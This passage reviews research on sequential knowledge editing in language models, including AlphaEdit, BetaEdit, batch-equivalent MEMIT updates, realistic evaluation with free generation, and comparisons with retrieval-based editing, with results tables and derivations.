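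AlphaEdit's lead is very large on LLaMA-3 and modest on GPT-J. With AlphaEdit, LLaMA-3 also kept its original scores on six language tasks through 3,000 edits, while the other editors had brought them close to zero by about 2,000. But locality in LLaMA-3 still fell by almost 22 points, so AlphaEdit doesn't protect all facts about neighbouring subjects.

### What a reproduction confirmed

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the released code on the same three models. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, all three measures were within about one point of the published values, and on zsRE they were within about two points.

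The scores for longer generated text did not match the published ones. The edited LLaMA-3 scored 3.4 for similarity to reference articles, against a published 32.4. The unedited model also scored only 3.6, against a published 24.1, so damage from editing alone can't explain the mismatch. Suresh and Hariharan suspected the code's fast text generator, which can mishandle prompts of different lengths in one batch. With a standard generator, the unedited model's scores moved toward the published ones, but the edited model's text remained incoherent. They couldn't determine whether the code or the editing was at fault.

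They also tried five newer or smaller models. The table shows CounterFact scores before and after 2,000 edits.

| Model | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 → 91.7 | 17.0 → 87.0 | 85.1 → 60.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 → 97.5 | 13.6 → 90.9 | 87.1 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7 → 99.8 | 18.8 → 88.8 | 84.0 → 80.0 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 46.4 → 48.9 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 54.5 → 49.7 |
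| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8 → 45.3 | 16.6 → 48.2 | 86.1 → 55.2 |

The Phi-3 result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit. Even before editing, the model gave the true object the higher probability only about half the time and scored 2% on zsRE, where the other Llama and Qwen models scored 30% to 41%, so something was probably wrong with the test. The failure on Gemma-2 is more convincing because that model's CounterFact scores look normal before editing. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the cause is a normalization step that Gemma-2 applies after the feed-forward layer. This step rescales the layer's output, but AlphaEdit searches for the new value as if the output went straight into the running state. They didn't test this explanation by changing the method.

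### Why a record of earlier edits helps

A penalty on $K_p$ protects earlier edits. It also protects general ability, which has nothing to do with those keys. According to the BetaEdit paper, this is because the penalty keeps the weights from growing. When new keys overlap with old ones, an editor without a record of the old keys repeatedly adds to the weights along the same directions. A history term shrinks the step along those directions, as ScopeEdit's recursive update does. The BetaEdit paper proves that this makes the total change smaller, assuming that no two updates work against each other.

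Making every update smaller doesn't achieve the same thing. When the BetaEdit paper doubled MEMIT's weight on old knowledge, or filled the history term with the keys of random subjects, the model's weights grew more slowly but editing performance got worse.

BetaEdit adds two protections to AlphaEdit. It restores MEMIT's preservation term to limit the leak, and every 1,000 edits it recomputes the null space so that earlier edits are protected as well. For new keys $K_t$ and residuals $R_t$, the update is

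$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^TP_t\,\big(\lambda_2I+(K_tK_t^T+C^{(t)})P_t\big)^{-1}$$

where $C^{(t)}$ combines the weighted covariance of ordinary keys with that of all earlier edits. The next table gives edit success on CounterFact, in percent, after 300, 5,000 and 10,000 edits made one at a time. An edit counts only if the new answer is the top prediction, and all three methods include a history term.

| Editor | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J | LLaMA-3-8B |
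|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 97.0 / 85.3 / 0 | 97.8 / 74.5 / 27.2 | 99.3 / 87.1 / 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 / 0 / 0 | 98.9 / 95.9 / 82.6 | 97.3 / 0 / 0 |
| BetaEdit | 98.0 / 90.3 / 78.5 | 98.8 / 96.6 / 86.0 | 96.8 / 89.0 / 73.2 |

BetaEdit lasts longest, but it still harms the model. After 10,000 edits, LLaMA-3's locality was 10.2%, compared with 21.8% before editing. Without its history term, BetaEdit scored zero on all three models after 2,000 edits, so projection and a leak penalty are not enough on their own.

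These results also make it less certain how much of AlphaEdit's lead in 2024 came from projection. With a history term, MEMIT still inserted 87.1% of facts into LLaMA-3 after 5,000 single edits, by which point AlphaEdit had failed. MEMIT's 65.7% in the 2024 comparison came after fewer edits and under a more lenient rule, so it looks like a score for MEMIT without this term, although Fang and colleagues' formula for sequential MEMIT includes it. Projection probably contributes something, since they found that adding it to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT improved editing scores by an average of 28%.

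The history term works well only when edits have distinct keys. If the editor takes keys from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", many edits have nearly the same key and conflict. With such keys, BetaEdit's success rate on LLaMA-3 was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. Several edits to one subject should cause a similar conflict.

### A sequential update that equals batch editing

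Liu and colleagues (the BetaEdit team and three co-authors) removed the gap between sequential and joint editing in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*. Their starting point is MEMIT's joint update. Let $r_i$ be the residual of fact $i$ on the original model, and let

$$A_j = C_0+\sum_{i=1}^{j}k_ik_i^T, \qquad B_j=\sum_{i=1}^{j}r_ik_i^T$$

The joint update for the first $j$ facts is $\Delta_j=B_jA_j^{-1}$. A new fact with key $k$ and residual $r$ adds one term to each sum. Since $B_j=\Delta_jA_j$ and $A_j=A_{j+1}-kk^T$, the new joint update is

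$$\Delta_{j+1} = (\Delta_jA_j+rk^T)A_{j+1}^{-1} = \Delta_j+(r-\Delta_jk)\,k^TA_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The editor therefore needs to store only the two running sums, or the current $\Delta_j$ and $A_j$, rather than the individual facts. The expression in brackets is the wanted change minus what earlier edits already contribute for this key. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, editors with only a history term use the same $A_{j+1}$ but don't subtract $\Delta_jk$.

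The subtraction would happen automatically if an editor measured its residual on the edited model against a fixed target $v$, because $v-W_jk=r-\Delta_jk$. Sequential editors usually search for a new target on the edited model instead, so the targets drift as the weights change. The batch-equivalent method takes its keys and targets from the original model, so the editor must keep a copy of that model.

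The equality holds in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can build up. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, computing each update from the two sums matched batch editing, with 91.3% success. A faster version that also updates the inverse of $A_j$ step by step reached only 81.2%. Liu and colleagues report that 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B took nine hours with this faster version, compared with 15 to 28 hours with other editors.

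Exact equivalence has a drawback when the same fact is edited twice, because the sums still contain the outdated version. The update then moves toward an average of the two targets, as MEMIT does for conflicting facts in one batch. An editor could subtract the outdated terms, but the published algorithm only adds new ones.

### How fast the weights can grow

Liu and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the size of the edited matrix after $t$ edits. Let $C_k$ be the maximum length of a key and $C_r$ the maximum length of a residual. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K_0K_0^T$, and $\alpha$ a lower bound on how much the keys vary, on average, in every direction.

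| Kind of editor | Upper limit on $\lVert W_t\rVert_F-\lVert W_0\rVert_F$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | Linear |
| Includes a history term | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$ | Logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | None |

The logarithm comes from summing the bounds on the weight change at each step. After $s$ edits, the matrix to be inverted is at least $s\alpha$ in every direction, so step $s$ changes the weights by at most $C_rC_k/(s\alpha)$. The sum of $1/s$ up to $t$ is at most $1+\log t$.

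A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Let the weight on ordinary text, every key and every residual equal 1. An editor that ignores earlier edits adds $1/2$ at each step, while one with a history term adds $1/(s+1)$ at step $s$. Making all $t$ edits in one batch would add $t/(t+1)$ in total.

| Edits | Ignores earlier edits | History term | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
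| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

The theorem guarantees less in practice than it seems to. Its last two limits depend on a condition that the edited keys can't yet meet after 10,000 edits, because keys in LLaMA-3-8B have 14,336 entries and that many edits can't cover every direction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the lengths $C_k$ and $C_r$ can also grow as a model breaks down. Measured weights are better evidence. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of the layer 4 matrix rose only from 170 after 1,000 batch-equivalent edits to 212 after 10,000.

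Adding a constraint after the update does not change an editor's growth rate. Liu and colleagues tested this by combining AlphaEdit, without its history term, with RECT, PRUNE and two similar methods, AdaEdit and SPHERE. Each delayed the collapse of LLaMA-3 by only a few hundred edits. REVIVE kept models working for much longer, but it applied edits in batches of 100, so 10,000 edits changed the weights only 100 times.

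### Qwen3-8B from 1,000 to 10,000 edits

The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores, in percent, after batch-equivalent MEMIT edits from CounterFact, made one at a time. MMLU tests general knowledge, and SST tests whether a model can judge the sentiment of film reviews.

| Edits | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | MMLU | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
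| 2,000 | 97.6 | 53.1 | 10.8 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 |

Edit success and general ability hold up well over long sequences of edits. Generalization to paraphrases is only about 50% from the start, so long sequences aren't the main reason edits fail on paraphrases.

Most of the gap between the 11.3% locality here and the 60% to 80% in other tests comes from the scoring rule. Those tests use a comparative rule, while this one requires the true object to be the model's top prediction, which it rarely is on CounterFact's neighbour prompts even for unedited models. Liu and colleagues give no score for the unedited Qwen3-8B. The closest figures are in the BetaEdit paper, which reports 14% to 15% for the unedited Qwen3-4B and about 22% for the unedited LLaMA-3-8B.

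Liu and colleagues' locality test must compare a model's output with the dataset's answers, although they define locality as keeping the original model's output. Under that definition an unedited model would score 100%, but GRACE and SERAC, which leave the original weights alone, scored only 21.6% on LLaMA-3. Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 20.8% on the same model after 10,000 edits, so it had changed few of the answers that were right to begin with. Qwen3-8B probably lost a larger share. If it started near 14%, its score of 8.8% means that it lost more than a third of its correct answers about neighbouring subjects.

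### Where the equivalence stops

The equivalence holds for edits to one layer, or to several layers whose targets don't depend on one another, as in the Qwen3-8B results. Standard MEMIT doesn't meet this condition because changing layer 4 alters the keys in layers 5 to 8, so sums collected for those layers become outdated as editing goes on.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways to handle this over 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. One takes the target values from the original model, and the other takes them from the model as edited so far. Each cell gives edit success, generalization and locality.

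| Method | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard batch MEMIT | 92.1 / 50.1 / 8.5 | 91.3 / 85.9 / 36.9 |
| Targets from the original model | 89.7 / 48.2 / 9.0 | 88.8 / 83.7 / 37.4 |
| Targets from the edited model | 93.8 / 48.1 / 8.3 | 98.3 / 89.9 / 37.8 |

Neither version equals the joint update, but taking targets from the edited model gave higher edit success than batch editing on both datasets. This may be because each search can correct errors left by earlier edits.

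### When AlphaEdit fails

Published studies put AlphaEdit's limit anywhere from about 2,000 edits to more than 10,000. The table shows its edit success on CounterFact in two studies. Suresh and Hariharan probably used batches of 100 for the longer runs, as in their other tests, and scored them with the comparative rule. The BetaEdit paper made edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the top prediction.

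| Model | Batches, 2,000 edits | Batches, 5,000 | Batches, 10,000 | Single edits, 5,000 | Single edits, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring, because a broken model can get 49% under the comparative rule and 0% under the stricter one.

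The batch results at 5,000 edits are also doubtful. Four very different models all scored between 48% and 49%, and GPT-J then apparently recovered to 97.8%. Sugawara and Okada measured 97.1% on GPT-2 XL after the same number of edits, and GPT-J still scored 95.9% after 5,000 single edits under the stricter rule. An error in those runs seems more likely than a limit shared by all four models. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. Their results at 10,000 edits are easier to trust for LLaMA-3 and GPT-J because the generalization scores, 60.8% and 89.7%, are close to the 56.9% and 86.8% that Zhang and colleagues found for AlphaEdit without REVIVE.

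The remaining differences come mostly from the model and the number of separate updates. GPT-J tolerates 10,000 edits far better than LLaMA-3, whether they are made in batches or one at a time. Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA-3 begins to fail after about 2,000 single edits. With batches of 100, it still works at 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan saw several of its language scores decline steadily after 5,000 to 7,000. On XSTest, which checks that a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound similar, LLaMA-3's score was stable up to about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply.

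## Edited models in realistic use, compared with retrieval

Many published success rates come from tests that give the edited model help it wouldn't get in ordinary use, where it has to write the whole answer to a question and decide where to stop. Researchers who tested edited models without that help found much lower success rates. A simple system that looks up new facts usually did better than any weight edit.

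### How teacher forcing raises scores

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct answer's earlier tokens instead of its own, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. Developers use this technique to train language models, but many editing studies also use it to score edited models.

In an invented example, an edited model is asked "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" The correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each name counted as one token, and the model gets the first token wrong.

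| Token | Answer so far, teacher forcing | Model's output | Answer so far, free generation | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Albert | – | Albert |
| 2 | Wilhelm | Conrad | Albert | Einstein |
| 3 | Wilhelm Conrad | Röntgen | Albert Einstein | full stop |

With teacher forcing, the model gets two of three tokens right and scores 67%, although a user would read "Albert Einstein". Part of this score may reflect what the model could already do before the edit, since "Conrad" is a likely word after "Wilhelm" in this context.

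Small error rates per token compound in free generation. If the model has a 90% chance of choosing each token of a three-token answer correctly when the earlier ones are right, it scores 90% on average under teacher forcing. In free generation, it gets the whole answer right only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time.

### Success when the model writes the answer itself

*The Mirage of Model Editing* introduces QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing datasets, one of which contains real Google searches. Yang and colleagues used it to correct wrong answers from three models, one edit at a time.

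Each edit was scored in two ways. The usual test gives the model only the question, applies teacher forcing, stops at the length of the correct answer and counts matching tokens. The realistic test puts an instruction before the question and lets the model write until it produces a stop signal, such as a full stop or a line break. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether the answer is right.

The table shows edit success on QAEdit in percent, first in the usual test and then in the realistic one. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store edits outside the original weights.

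| Editor | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 → 61.1 | 100.0 → 56.2 | 100.0 → 56.0 |
| MEND | 94.2 → 33.3 | 90.3 → 54.4 | – |
| ROME | 95.5 → 58.5 | 84.5 → 55.5 | 98.7 → 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 → 55.2 | 85.0 → 56.3 | 96.7 → 64.9 |
| GRACE | 98.3 → 1.2 | 99.1 → 1.8 | 99.9 → 1.8 |
| WISE | 99.8 → 21.6 | 97.9 → 2.4 | 91.0 → 12.1 |

Across all these runs, success averaged 95.6% in the usual test and 38.9% in the realistic one. It also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so little of the drop comes from the new questions.

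### Which part of the usual test hides the failures

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed the usual test into the realistic test one part at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual test) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
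| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Free generation | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Language model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides where to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing and the length cutoff the worst faults of the usual test. In these figures, the cutoff matters more than teacher forcing for every editor except GRACE. Removing the cutoff lowered ROME's score by 22.7 points, compared with 7.9 for removing teacher forcing. GRACE's score fell most when the researchers added the instruction, because its edits barely carry over to a different prompt.

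The cutoff hides whatever the model writes after the right answer. One edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Asked when April Fools' Day ends, another answered "April 1st" and then added that this date ends at noon on April 2nd. Under the judge's instructions, a repeated answer counts as wrong, although a user could still find the right name in it. Part of the drop therefore occurs because edited models don't stop after the right answer, rather than because they lack the fact.

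After 1,000 single edits in a row, ROME, MEMIT, MEND and GRACE all had success rates of 2.2% or less in the realistic test on QAEdit. FT-M kept 23% to 53% of its edits, depending on the model, but its locality was only 0.4% to 20.4%. Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit or retrieval.

### A benchmark that includes retrieval

Ren and colleagues tested both, along with nine other editors. Their benchmark, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses free generation and measures edit success, generalization, locality and portability. The main models are Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it was trained to imitate that larger reasoning model. The facts come from zsRE, the counterfactual Wikidata set and ELKEN, a dataset of events. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grades the answers,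 and its grades matched human judgments in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

The retrieval baseline, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), stores new facts as text. For each question, it retrieves the most relevant facts, filters them and puts them in the prompt. The table shows results, in percent, for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 on zsRE after one edit and after a sequence of edits.

| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
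|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 → 1 | 42 → 0 | 3.0 → 0 | 18.0 → 0 |
| MEND | 36 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 10.5 → 0 | 15.5 → 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 → 46 | 24 → 35 | 13.5 → 8.0 | 8.9 → 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31 → 38 | 3 → 3 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| SCR | 85 → 90 | 84 → 90 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 41.9 → 45.3 |

AlphaEdit was the only weight editor in the table that still worked after the sequence of edits, but the edited model could rarely use the new facts to answer related questions. With SCR, the model answered nearly half of those questions correctly.

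The locality scores are low even without an edit, which suggests that the judge compared answers with the dataset's answers rather than the model's earlier ones. A separate check compared the model's answers to unrelated questions before and after sequential editing. The share that stayed exactly the same was 1.3% with AlphaEdit, 46.0% with SCR and 100% with GRACE. Retrieval therefore also changes some of these answers, although a reworded answer can still be correct.

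SCR also did best on ordinary models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after all the zsRE edits, AlphaEdit had 69.5% edit success and 8.6% portability, compared with 84.4% and 46.4% for SCR. AlphaEdit's results depended heavily on its settings. In a separate test on the same model, a tenfold increase in the penalty on update size raised its success from 37.2% to 66.7%. On Llama-2 and Mistral, sequential editing with AlphaEdit failed at both penalty settings.

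The gap was similarly large for events, which involve several connected facts. After sequential editing of Llama-3.1, portability was 14.2% with AlphaEdit and 53.0% with SCR. This comparison somewhat favours retrieval, because SCR received the original description of each event, while the weight editors received separate triples that GPT-4o had extracted from it.

### How a reasoning model argues its way back

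A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its final answer. ROME and AlphaEdit make the new answer probable right after the question, but their losses don't cover the text the model writes several sentences later, which may cast doubt on its first answer.

One edit changed the constellation that contains the star Tau Herculis from "Hercules" to "Hornax". The edited DeepSeek model began its reasoning with "Hornax", but then explained that Hornax was the Latin name for the constellation Hercules, decided that it must be the star's name, and gave "Hercules" as its final answer.

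The model doesn't always return to the old fact. After an edit that made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, the model wrote "Dagobert?" and immediately expressed doubt. It then described Eteocles as a king of the Franks and named Clovis I as his father. Dagobert was a Frankish king, so the edit seems to have led the model to associate Eteocles with Frankish history, where its other knowledge favoured a different father. In a third case, the model drifted from a question about Kanye West's child to a film role that it had made up.

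The model may drop the edited answer at each new check. If the chance were 20% per check, the answer would survive three checks about half the time.

These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens. The inserted facts are also false and sometimes absurd, such as one that made the Persian king Darius III the spouse of the mythical Atreus. Users would normally want a model to reject such a claim after thinking about it. A true correction would conflict less with the model's other knowledge, and the model might keep it more often after reasoning.

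### What retrieval costs

Retrieval makes every answer slower. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit, but the edited model then answered a question in 0.83 seconds. The retrieval method SCR needed no editing time, but each question took 1.75 seconds with 1,000 stored facts. At these speeds, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits take almost four hours. The faster answers make up for that time after about 15,000 questions, so weight editing would use less computing time for a busy service.

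Retrieval also leaves the old fact in the weights. The model gives the old answer when it is run without the stored facts, and may do so when a question fails to retrieve the right fact. When SCR retrieved one fact per question, edit success was 80% with 100 stored facts and 76% with 1,000. Retrieving three facts raised these figures to 95% and 86%. Guo and colleagues showed, by retraining edited models, that weight edits don't reliably remove old facts either.

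Three of the benchmark's five authors also developed SCR, but other teams, including Cohen and colleagues with RippleEdits, had already found that putting new facts in the prompt worked better than weight editing. A more important limit is that neither Ren and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested the newest weight editors, such as REVIVE, BetaEdit and the batch-equivalent update.

In Ren and colleagues' tests, weight editing beat retrieval on one measure, edit success after single edits to Qwen3-14B, where ROME scored 68.5% and SCR 49.3%. SCR's score is odd because it rose to 85.4% with the full set of stored facts, which should have made the right one harder to find. SCR did better on paraphrases, and its portability was 34.7%, compared with 5.5% for ROME.

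AlphaEdit also did little harm to reasoning when the number of edits was small. After 100 edits, the distilled DeepSeek model averaged 53.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 53.5% before editing. After 100 ROME edits, it scored zero. Ren and colleagues write that they do not reject weight editing entirely and that it may still work under carefully constrained conditions. Yang and colleagues also consider efficient weight editing worth pursuing.

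Ren and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding SCR's retrieval to models they had already edited. With 1,000 facts, AlphaEdit plus retrieval had almost the same edit success as retrieval alone (85.3% compared with 84.8%), but much lower portability (29.5% compared with 46.3%). The edits seem to have made the model worse at using the retrieved text.

### Telling good evidence from bad after editing

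Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, tested for this kind of damage by making 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then checking 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the unedited model knew well.

For each fact, Anand wrote four passages. One agreed with the model's memory. The other three stated a competing answer, either as a genuine update, as a plain false claim or as a claim with unsupported authority behind it. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the measure was

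$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}}\mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c)$$

where $y_{\text{mem}}$ is the answer that the unedited model remembers and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is the competing one. A positive value means that the model favours the competing answer. If the model responds to each fact and passage differently, $M$ varies widely. A smaller spread means that it treats them more alike.

Anand also tested whether the model's confidence still separated its right decisions from its wrong ones. The method ranks decisions from most to least confident, using the margin between the two answers as the measure of confidence. It then calculates the error rate up to each decision in the ranking and averages those rates. Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. If the wrong one is the least confident, the error rates after one, two, three and four decisions are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which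 average 6%. If it's the most confident, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, which average 52%. Accuracy is 75% in both cases, but the model's confidence helps identify the error only in the first.

The table shows results after 1,000 edits. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU. The spread is for plain false claims, relative to the unedited model. The last column shows the increase in the average error rate just described. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, and here it uses cautious settings.

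| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Spread of $M$ | Increase in average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise | 62.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| LoRA, cautious | 62.8 | 0.64 | 10.7 |
| MEMIT | 60.5 | 0.62 | 10.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5 | 0.53 | 16.4 |

LoRA and MEMIT reduced the model's ability to discriminate by about the same amount, but LoRA made the model more likely to keep its remembered answers, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept the passage. General damage doesn't seem to explain the loss, because random noise strong enough to cut the MMLU score to 37.3% raised the average error by only 8.8 points, less than MEMIT did.

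The claim that LoRA did this without reducing accuracy calls for caution, because the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 9.8 to 29.0. The MMLU scores are all multiples of a quarter of a point, which suggests a sample of only 400 questions, so the test could miss a small drop in accuracy. The effect also appeared on Mistral-7B, but its size varied more than threefold with the order of the edits.

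In a second test, the model answered questions using retrieved documents. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one, the same three for every version of the model. Accuracy was 59.2% before editing, 47.1% after LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. Ordinary searches rarely return such an even mix of conflicting documents, so this was a stress test rather than a measure of typical use.

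### Perfect edit success in a broken model

The model edited with AlphaEdit scored 27.5% on MMLU, close to guessing, yet edit success was still 100%. The same happened in two of the other four main combinations of model and editor, both on Mistral, where MMLU fell to 24.3% with MEMIT and to 21.3% with a more aggressive version of LoRA. Locality looked normal throughout, so the standard editing measures did not reveal the loss of general knowledge.

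Under the comparative rule, edit success can stay this high even in a model that can no longer answer other questions.

Whether 1,000 AlphaEdit edits destroyed the model depended on their order and batch size. The same edits in two other orders gave MMLU scores of 24.5% and 51.8%. Batches of 200 gave 57.5% and batches of 50 gave 22.8%, in line with the earlier evidence that the number of separate updates matters. Anand estimated the key covariance from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened the protection that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit give to ordinary text.
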